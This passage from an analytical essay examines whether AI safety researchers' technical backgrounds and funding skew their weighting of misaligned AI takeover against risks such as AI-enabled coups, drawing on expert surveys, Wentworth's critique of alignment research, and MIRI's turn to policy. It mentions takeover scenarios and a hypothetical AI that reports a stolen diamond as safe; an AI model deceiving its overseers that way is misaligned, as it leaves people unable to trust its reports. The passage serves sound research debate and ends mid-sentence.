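More money for advocacy would not necessarily bring more attention to neglected dangers either. Dickens assumes that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, and he wants advocates to emphasise that risk. He discusses AI-enabled coups only briefly, partly because he sees "no visible path" to solving such problems before transformative AI arrives. Critch complains that people ignore problems with no solution in sight, and Dickens's reasoning is similar, although he explicitly calls these problems important. Funding every project on his list of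 ideas for reducing extinction risk could leave the chance of a coup almost unchanged.

### Which came first, the money or the researchers?

In 2015 at least, some AI researchers were asking for safety research before there was much money for it. Kumar reports that Musk made his donation after seeing leading AI researchers sign an open letter calling for such work. "I agree with them," he said. The competition was based on a document on research priorities, which also came out of the Puerto Rico conference.

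Researchers influenced government funding in a similar way. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that an official at the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell, a technical researcher, then urged the agency to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals, and so helped to create funding for technical research.

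Plenty of technical researchers applied. Open Philanthropy added its money to the 2015 competition because there were more good proposals than Musk's $6 million for the first round could cover. Looking back in 2017, it thought it would probably not have wanted to fund the six policy and strategy projects directly, but that nine other projects were promising enough that it might have. (It counted fewer policy projects than the table above does, perhaps because it discussed grants to effective altruists separately.) Its assessment supports the idea that funders had money for policy but found few proposals they liked. But Open Philanthropy had only reviewed the projects briefly, and said it had little confidence in its judgement.

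Reviewers can also affect which proposals get funded, and some of them had technical backgrounds. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the head of Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy believed that none of them would have advanced without him. Four eventually won grants. An expert in law or diplomacy might have argued successfully for different proposals.

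Personal connections were also common, but they did not all favour technical work. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with MIRI's director, and that five applicants had connections with the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked. MIRI won the grant for its mathematical agenda, and Bostrom won the largest policy grant.

Even within technical research, the subjects that received money depended partly on which applicants completed the process. The organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because the application seemed too much work for so little money. Some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason why few of the winning projects were about deep learning, the method behind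 most of today's AI.

The 2015 grants were too small to have created many technical researchers. Open Philanthropy noted that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Most of the winners were already working in their subjects. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. If this happened, the technical share of the grants overstates how much new alignment research they funded, and relabeling their work gave those researchers no particular reason to change their minds about AI takeover.

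CSET is better evidence that money can create jobs and fill them. It did not exist before Open Philanthropy's grant, and by the time its funding passed $100 million, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. But the grant also depended on finding the right person. Open Philanthropy said that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, and that the grant was the best chance it could expect for some time to fill the gap in advice to policymakers. A funder could reasonably have waited several years for someone with his experience, and could also have spent those years training people who might have become suitable.

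Karnofsky thought money could change what researchers work on. He suggested offering a prize of perhaps $1 billion for an important result in alignment, and one risk he listed was that it would, "by design", divert people from their existing work. If he is right, funders are partly responsible for the mix of skills in the field, even when they only choose the best of the proposals they receive.

The 2015 competition offers a way to measure this. About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy offered its money. Someone could compare the people who ran those projects with applicants who narrowly missed out, and see how many in each group were still working on AI safety ten years later. The groups would be too small for a precise answer, but a large difference would suggest that grants keep researchers in the field. To find out whether the grants also changed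 how researchers judged the danger, someone would have needed to ask both groups for a risk allocation before the winners were announced.

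## Do technical researchers weigh the risks differently from policy researchers?

If technical skills bias people's views of AI risk, technical researchers should attribute a larger share of the total risk to misaligned takeover than policy researchers do. Testing this prediction requires asking both groups to divide the risk among its causes. Most expert surveys cover only the likelihood of a catastrophe, or include only one of the two groups. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a survey in which both groups divided the risk this way, but they published only a summary, which doesn't compare the two groups' answers.

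### AI safety leaders in 2026

The most recent survey of the field's leaders addressed the question indirectly. In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security answered questions about AI risk and where resources should go. The summit is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent disaster for humanity. The results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers.

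The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because some people gave very high answers, including nine who said 70% or more. The median respondent also thought there was an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

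Respondents didn't have to divide the 25% among causes, and it isn't clear whether it includes power concentration. If a dictator used AI to rule the world forever, almost everyone would be disempowered, but a human would still be in charge. One respondent counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. Another pointed out that most people have little control over their lives even now. Two respondents who were equally afraid of a dictator could therefore have given quite different totals.

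Respondents also rated whether the field should put more or fewer resources into each risk, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, which overlaps heavily with power concentration, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents could then choose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed a significant increase. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

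These leaders were clearly aware of power concentration, but like Davidson, they may have wanted more work on it without thinking it the most likely danger. A respondent who thought misaligned takeover made up 60% of the risk but already received 80% of the money could reasonably have asked for it to get less. One respondent wrote that their scores mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected.

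The published results don't separate technical from policy people, but they do group respondents by when they expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. This makes sense if people think alignment is solvable given enough time. A gap between technical and policy researchers could therefore come from different forecasts of AI progress, so a good test would need to record those forecasts too.

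### Invitations and memos

One critic objected that the survey had measured an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, gave them memos in which prominent members of the community called for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, then polled them and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

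The survey's author accepted that the group was selected for agreement and that some people had seen the memos and the agenda before answering, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers recommended some memos at the start, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of AI that does what its owners want did very well, while some of the recommended ones did not. The author had also run the survey partly because people were already disagreeing about resources, so many respondents would have had opinions on this already. Many had probably answered before reading anything, though the author lacked full data on this.

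The votes suggest that interest in power concentration was widespread among the attendees, but they don't resolve the complaint about who was invited, because only those invited could vote. The memos probably don't explain the whole result. Even if they had raised every respondent's score for AI-enabled human takeover by half a point, the average without them would still have been +0.28. Comparing responses from before and after the memos appeared would give a better estimate of their effect.

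Other commenters named groups that the summit may have underrepresented, including MIRI, Pause AI and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the groups on one such list were decently represented. People at MIRI tend to be extremely worried about misaligned AI, so a summit with more of them might have given misaligned takeover a positive score.

The critic also found the question about resources confusing. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have voted for more of everything. Anyone who assumed a fixed budget and wanted more work on coups had to cut something else, and misaligned takeover would be an obvious choice. The −0.14 is so close to zero that a few such respondents could account for it.

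### Three scenarios out of five

The 2020 survey addresses this question much more directly. In August of that year, Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56%). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". The answers show how respondents divided the risk among these categories, though critics of the field would choose different ones.

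| Scenario | What happens | Is misaligned AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans lose all control of the future | Yes |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans lose some control of the future | Yes |
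| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans | No |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind | No |

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander (2021) wrote that no scenario stood out. He was surprised that people misusing AI did not rank well above a more speculative danger like superintelligence.

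But three of the five scenarios describe misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%. Each scenario averaged between 15% and 18%, so the three misalignment scenarios add up to 45% to 54%, compared with 30% to 36% for war and misuse together. On average, respondents spread their probability almost evenly over the five scenarios, so misalignment got the largest share because it had the most scenarios.

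Clarke and colleagues chose these scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions, so if the field had a blind spot, the survey would have had it too. Three of the five scenarios were kinds of misalignment, so a respondent with no opinion who gave each scenario the same probability would have put 60% of the total on misalignment. In Fischhoff's car experiment, splitting a cause in two made it seem more important. The balance might have been very different if the survey had merged the three kinds of misalignment and divided misuse into terrorism, dictatorship and rule by an AI company.

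Power concentration fell under misuse instead of having its own scenario. Alexander's explanation of misuse includes a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever, billionaires who become a permanent ruling class, and terrorists with new weapons. Someone who thought coups were very likely and terrorism very unlikely could have given misuse the same 12% as someone who thought the opposite.

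The AI researchers gave "other scenarios" a higher median than any scenario on the list, so in this respect they did better than the students and mechanics in the car experiment, who put too little under "all other problems". Most of the other scenarios they described in the comments had no public write-up. Nobody knows how much they should have given this category, though. The organisers also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Strictly, this includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented. The organisers meant to include such cases but doubted that many respondents thought of them.

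Individual respondents divided probability among the scenarios far less evenly than the medians suggest. Almost all (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, and for every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. Respondents also reported low confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

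### What the policy people feared in 2020

The most direct evidence on the prediction is a description by Alexander, who had seen the unpublished paper. He reported "a slight tendency" for people to worry more about scenarios related to their own field. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about failing to solve hard optimisation problems. He found the graphs difficult to read but thought the difference was something like 10% versus 15%.

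Critics of the field would expect this pattern, but its size is uncertain because Alexander did not say exactly which scenarios the groups disagreed about. If technical researchers gave one of the three misalignment scenarios 15%, policy researchers gave it 10%, and the groups agreed on the other two, misalignment's total share would be 5 percentage points higher among technical researchers. If the groups differed by that much on all three, the gap would be 15 points.

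Answers also varied a lot across the whole sample, so you couldn't have predicted much about how someone divided the risk from whether they did technical or policy work. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, answers differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points, more than twice the difference Alexander saw between the groups. A quarter of respondents gave the scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

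Some of the gap may come from how people classified the same events. Suppose two countries race to build advanced AI, one of them deploys a system it has not tested properly, and the system takes over. A technical researcher might call this misalignment, while a policy researcher who blames the race might put it under war or "other scenarios". In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), Clarke wrote that several respondents had pointed out that the scenarios overlapped, and suspected that people had interpreted them differently without the organisers noticing. The organisers had tried to fix the overlap while testing the questions, but one tester would ask for mutually exclusive scenarios and the next would ask them to undo the change.

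The organisers also did not choose their comparisons in advance, which Clarke called a reason to be more sceptical of their conclusions. With 75 people and six possible answers, anyone who compares enough groups will find some differences due to chance. But the prediction about technical and policy researchers is an obvious one to check, so it is less suspect than an odd pattern that someone noticed afterwards.

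The raw answers could show how large the gap is if someone added up each respondent's answers for the three misalignment scenarios and compared the two groups. One of the three organisers would have to do this, because they promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw data. Even if the two groups agreed, that would not show that the field is unbiased, because both may have learned about AI risk from the same incomplete lists.

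Clarke and colleagues also asked whether respondents had changed their minds since their first year in the field, and 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. None of the other surveys comes as close to a before-and-after comparison, and the result does not fit the idea that years of work on AI safety make people more and more convinced of the fear the field began with. However, people may misremember what they used to think, and the survey missed those who had left the field. Some respondents may also have kept misaligned AI's share of the total the same but moved probability from "Superintelligence" to the other two misalignment scenarios, which Christiano described only in 2019.

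### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk about misaligned AI specifically (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He contacted about 117 people, including staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, and received 44 replies (38%).

He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", which is close to a definition of misalignment. The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second. Respondents could also tick boxes to show that they had done a lot of technical safety research,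 a lot of governance or strategy research, or both.

Bensinger plotted the technical and strategy researchers separately but did not analyse the differences. He did publish the anonymous answers, and sorting them by the boxes people ticked gives these medians:

| Group | People | Too little technical research | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 26 | 22.5% | 35% |
| Technical researchers, without those who named MIRI as their employer | 22 | 20% | 30% |
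| Strategy and governance researchers | 10 | 12% | 16.5% |

The table leaves out two people who ticked both boxes and six who ticked neither. The technical researchers' median estimate for misaligned AI was about twice the strategy researchers', and MIRI's famously pessimistic staff account for only a small part of the difference.

Ten strategy researchers are too few for much confidence in this gap. Six of them put the risk from misaligned AI at 18% or less, and the other four put it at 50% or more. Two more answers of 50% would have raised their median from 16.5% to 34%. The technical researcher gave the higher answer in about 62% of all possible pairs of one technical and one strategy researcher, counting ties as half. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time, according to a standard rank test.

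The strategy researchers who named an employer all worked at Open Philanthropy or the Future of Humanity Institute, so differences between workplaces may explain some of the gap. The institute is the only workplace in the data with both kinds of researcher. Its three technical researchers estimated the risk from misaligned AI at 10%, 40% and 56%, and its four strategy researchers estimated it at 10%, 12%, 15% and 50%. The gap appears within the institute too, but seven people is a small sample.

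Even a reliable gap would not show that the two groups weigh misaligned AI differently against other risks, because Bensinger did not ask about the other risks. Suppose a technical researcher puts the total risk at 50% and the risk from misaligned AI at 35%, while a strategy researcher puts them at 20% and 16%. The technical researcher's estimate for misaligned AI is more than twice as high, but it makes up a smaller share of her total (70%, compared with 80% for the strategy researcher). The survey results would look the same whether technical researchers overrated misalignment in particular or were more pessimistic about every risk.

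The two groups may differ more clearly over what technical research could achieve. Three of the ten strategy researchers put the risk from misaligned AI at 50% but the risk from too little technical research at only 10% to 20%, so they thought even an enormous research effort would leave most of the danger in place. Only one of the 26 technical researchers gave answers 30 or more points apart. One of the three strategy researchers explained that work on how people deploy AI seemed very important and did not count as technical research. Another said their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading of the question about misaligned AI.

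The design of a survey can matter as much as the respondents' jobs. In the 2020 survey, the median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI of any kind was 10%. Nine months later, the median in Bensinger's survey was 30% for misaligned AI alone, even though the narrower danger can't be more likely than the broader one. Although the two surveys went to several of the same organisations, their medians differed by 20 points, slightly more than the gap between technical and strategy researchers in Bensinger's survey.

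Several things could explain why estimates were higher in Bensinger's survey than in the 2020 survey. MIRI staff made up 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the 2020 survey. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he considered the risk high. The 2020 respondents chose their total risk estimate from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Clarke thought Bensinger's phrase about a drastically less valuable future sounded more likely than "existential catastrophe", though they were meant to be roughly equivalent.

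Bensinger had expected more worry than he found. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Among respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategy research, 11 out of 19 (58%) gave an answer above 10% to a similar question about the risk from too little research. He thought the gap was at least partly because the field had changed since 2017.

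### AI researchers outside the field

If a technical education made people overrate the risk of misaligned AI, the many computer scientists who don't work on safety should tend to overrate it too. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

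| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups had technical backgrounds, so a technical education can't explain why the safety researchers were so much more worried. People who were already worried may have chosen to work on safety, or the researchers may have learned something there that worried them. The comparison is fragile, though, because safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Most of them had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship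 that paid for the study.

Field thinks much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The concern may also have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

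Field tested directly whether reading changes opinions by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the passages had made a difference. This is some reason to doubt that a few memos changed many minds at the 2026 summit. But a memo by a respected colleague may persuade people more than a passage in a stranger's questionnaire.

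Field did not survey policy researchers or ask anyone how much of the risk comes from each cause, but a few written comments touch on the subject. Asked about misconceptions, one respondent said the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not AI destroying humanity. Another was more worried about gradual harms to society, such as fake news, inequality and military confrontation. Both had the technical training that supposedly leads people to worry most about misaligned AI.

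An older poll also found less worry among ordinary AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. According to Alexander's summary, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative areas put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in normal technical AI research put it at around 7%.

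The groups also differed in how many people replied and in how fast they expected AI to improve. The response rates and dates in this table come from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, and the superintelligence estimates come from the poll's results page on the PT-AI website. All dates and estimates are medians.

| Group | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
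|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2040 | 50% |

The most-cited authors and the people at the general intelligence conferences expected human-level AI at the same time but disagreed about what would happen next. Anyone who is nearly certain that machines will soon far surpass people has an additional reason to worry about losing control of them. The low response rate in the Greek association could also have biased its results, though the direction is unknown.

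Conferences on artificial general intelligence attract many programmers, and their attendees stand out for their interest in machines that don't yet exist, so it would be a mistake to read the 20% and the 7% as the views of non-technical and technical people. Müller and Bostrom also asked about the effects of superintelligence in general, so the answers cover war and dictatorship as well as misaligned AI.

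Newer surveys are much larger but have the same limitation. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the median answer to both sets of questions about extinction was 5%. That is a fifth of the median at the 2026 summit, although the questions and dates differ.

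Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected funding from effective altruists had influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions. AI Impacts responded to a related concern, that people unworried about extinction had quit the survey partway through. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, and even if the other 5% had been the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%. This does not account for people who never opened the survey.

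A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and its results suggest even less concern. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Nearly everyone in these large samples does technical work, so there is no policy group to compare them with. A researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction also doesn't show how much of that risk they attribute to misaligned AI, which could be all of it or none.

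## Is alignment the problem these researchers can solve?

The streetlight comparison assumes that mathematicians and programmers have the skills to solve alignment but not those needed for policy and security. Some of the field's harshest internal critics dispute that these researchers can solve alignment. They think researchers have settled on whichever alignment problems they can make progress on and have largely given up on the ones that matter most. It is also doubtful that these researchers lack the skills for policy and security, because much of that work needs people who know how AI systems are built.

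### Alice and Bob

John Wentworth once hoped that alignment researchers would agree on their basic questions and methods and then advance much faster. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explains why he gave up that hope. He believes that most people in AI safety work on easy problems instead of the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He links to other essays for most of the argument and focuses on how the field got into this state.

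His main explanation is a selection effect. Two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, join a training programme or get a small grant. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. For example, a system might be guarding a diamond that people can see only through a camera when a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The system may have detected the theft but still report that the diamond is safe, if its training rewarded answers that matched the camera picture.

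After a few months Alice understands why this problem is so hard. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance, the part of policy work that needs technical knowledge. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. He soon has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

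This process can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 30% of the first group and 80% of the second stay in alignment. After three years, about one person still works on the hard problems and about 26 work on the easy ones. Roughly 95% of those who remain work on easy problems, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

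Wentworth adds a version about AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two prominent thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views, read generously, allow that racing is sometimes good. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, perhaps sincerely, and keeps racing. Both advisers are technical people, so in this story the executive's choice reflects commercial interest rather than any difference in their skills.

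Moves like Alice's could distort comparisons between technical and policy researchers. She leaves alignment for policy because she has learned how hard alignment is. If many people do the same, some of those most pessimistic about alignment will answer surveys as policy researchers, while the optimists stay in technical work. The gap between the two groups would then shrink or even reverse, however their training had affected their views. The three strategy researchers in Bensinger's survey who feared misaligned AI but expected little from more technical research answered as Alice might.

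### Carol and the physicists

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he also sees newcomers turn away from hard problems before anyone could have cut their funding. His example is Carol, who is also studying how to get AI systems to report what they know. She notices that if a system can tamper with its sensors, people may never find out that something has gone wrong, so they can't fix it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and goes back to something easier.

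Carol makes her excuses afterwards. She may introduce an assumption that simplifies the problem and claim that the problem would be impossible without it. She may call her work a useful step, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems for her. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her work helps, because her friends behave as though it does. He expects that if someone argued Carol out of one excuse, she would soon make another.

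Critch complained that people disbelieve in problems they can't see how to solve, and Carol is doing something similar with a problem inside alignment. But her mistake would lead her to underestimate the chance of misaligned takeover, because she wrongly believes that her work is solving the problem. If Wentworth has described the field accurately, its technical researchers may underestimate the danger that other critics say they exaggerate.

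Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through effective altruist student groups. These attract typical science and engineering undergraduates from typical universities, who in his view don't know enough to see how to start on the hardest problems. He thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself and says ability matters more than credentials. He has noticed that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see places to start where others don't. He would like to recruit more of them and keep them mostly apart from the existing field, so that they encourage one another to work on the central problems.

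Critics such as Boucher want the field to listen to people outside mathematics and computer science, while Wentworth wants it to recruit people who know more mathematics than its current researchers. Both think recruiters have chosen the wrong people, but following Wentworth's advice would make the field even more technical.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that nearly everybody in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that the field has no way of recognising real progress. He thought another billion dollars in funding would mostly produce noise. But he was less hopeful than Wentworth about recruiting from other subjects. He warned that people who excelled in fields where they could quickly check their results may not do as well in alignment,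 where they can't, so paying celebrated geniuses would not be enough to get great alignment research.

Some readers of Wentworth's post also doubted that physics was the right qualification. One thought the hard parts of alignment require a willingness to stay confused for years, which is rare and can't be inferred from a degree. Wentworth replied that he valued physicists largely because they know many mathematical tools. He said people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand.

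### Does partial progress count?

One reply to Wentworth compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. For years, some specialists in language and vision dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that missed the essence of language, and many academics ignored some of the most important papers when they came out. Researchers who simply made the networks bigger then achieved far more than the specialists had expected. Alignment work that looks superficial may likewise be the first step towards a solution.

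Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is poor, and that progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like working on it directly. But he objected that the poor work in alignment is also the most popular. He suggested asking whether a piece of research would still be useful once somebody had solved the rest of the problem, and thought much alignment research would fail this test.

Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He thought most of that work was poor too, but that it might plausibly solve the core problems given about ten times as long as the field seems to have. The exception is large, because interpretability is one of the areas where progress is easiest, and it was the subject of about half the fellows' final presentations at MATS in 2023–24.

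Partial progress can also be useful when nobody solves the whole problem. A method that controls only the next generation of AI systems would reduce the chance that one of them causes a disaster, and it might give people a few more years to find something better. Wentworth would recognise this as one of Carol's excuses, but an excuse can be true, and we can't use his account of flinching to tell a rationalisation from a good reason. It would be better to test whether methods developed on today's systems still work on more capable ones.

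Theorists can also favour problems they know how to work on. A mathematician can spend years proving results about idealised agents, and colleagues can check every step without learning whether any of it applies to a real AI system. Another commenter made roughly this point, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regularly checking it against reality. A different commenter thought Wentworth had been too quick to let Alice give up, since nobody had shown that her problem was impossible.

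The alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrives, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. They were nevertheless most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can or tend to do), and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like the first two because progress in them is tangible, measurable and prestigious, which is close to Wentworth's explanation.

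That suspicion is only a guess about motives, and AE Studio, where Berg and colleagues work, has a stake in it because the company pursues neglected approaches to alignment, most of which would probably fall into the unpopular theory category. Respondents may also have ranked evaluations highly because they expected to need them soon. Still, a majority of respondents chose alignment, or stayed with it, while thinking that the field was not on course to succeed, which fits badly with the idea that they see alignment as the problem they know how to solve.

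### MIRI after mathematics

MIRI's 2015 research agenda was a list of mathematical problems. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and made an international agreement to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI its main political aim. Nate Soares, who had helped write the 2015 agenda, later wrote a book for the general public with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

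MIRI's governance researchers now work on what such an agreement would need. They favour building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide, and then using it to halt the most advanced work. They have also considered what might happen if the United States government instead raced to build advanced AI and gain control over everyone else, a scenario close to what other critics call power concentration.

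MIRI changed its work almost completely. A headcount that once classed it as a technical organisation would now have to class much of it as policy. But its leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, still put misaligned takeover far ahead of other dangers. They kept this fear after losing confidence in their mathematical tool for dealing with it, so the fear did not depend on having the tool.

The engineer's example shows how this can happen. She put misaligned takeover at 10% and thought her research could remove one hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Suppose she later decides that alignment is much harder than she had thought, so that her research would remove only one thousandth of the risk, or 0.01 points. If campaigning for a treaty could remove one five-hundredth, or 0.02 points, she should leave research and campaign. Her estimate of how likely each danger is need not change, although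 in practice learning that alignment is harder would also give her a reason to think takeover more likely.

MIRI is only one organisation, and an unusually worried one. Yudkowsky feared misaligned AI long before there was an agenda for mathematicians to work on, so MIRI's work is easier to explain as a result of that belief than as its cause. This is evidence against a training effect in which MIRI's leaders formed their views during the mathematical years and never reconsidered them.

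### Technical staff ask for a brake

In the survey by Berg and colleagues, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Almost any lasting pause would depend on laws or agreements, which these researchers' technical skills could not provide. Their support suggests that most of them don't believe only technical work can help.

The researchers' values seem to have affected their answers. Berg and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict people's opinions from their scores on tests of personality and values. Of these scores, how much someone valued liberty best predicted whether they supported a pause. The model didn't include people's training, so the analysis can't show whether training or values mattered more.

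A much larger group of technical people asked for political help in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted an international effort to develop both technical and governance tools, because no company or country can slow AI development alone.

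The reason for the request was political. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the danger remains. Better alignment research would make each system safer but would not remove the pressure to release the next one too early.

The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures on the statement the day after its publication and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). An early copy of the list has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories on that copy, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

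Most of the job titles on that list are in research or engineering, and the signatories include chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta. Rohin Shah and Alex Irpan, who wrote in Google DeepMind's technical plan that governance was the other half of the picture, also signed. But the list also includes a recruiter, a labour economist and several people who sell AI products. Job titles also don't show what people studied.

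The signatures are good evidence that many technical people want political remedies, but weaker evidence of what most of them think, since thousands of employees at the same companies did not sign. They also give little evidence of how much of the risk the signatories attribute to each cause, since someone could sign out of fear of misaligned AI, of terrorists, or of a rival country. A person who mainly feared power concentration might even hesitate to sign, because whoever could slow everyone else's AI development would hold a great deal of power.

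### Which projects need a programmer?

The other half of the critics' assumption is that the neglected work needs skills the field doesn't have. Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors on coups, made a list that helps to check this. Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) is his collection of projects that are not primarily about aligning or controlling AI. He gave each project one or more of eight labels for the skills it needs, including machine learning, governance, forecasting, advocacy and writing. Counting the labels gives this table:

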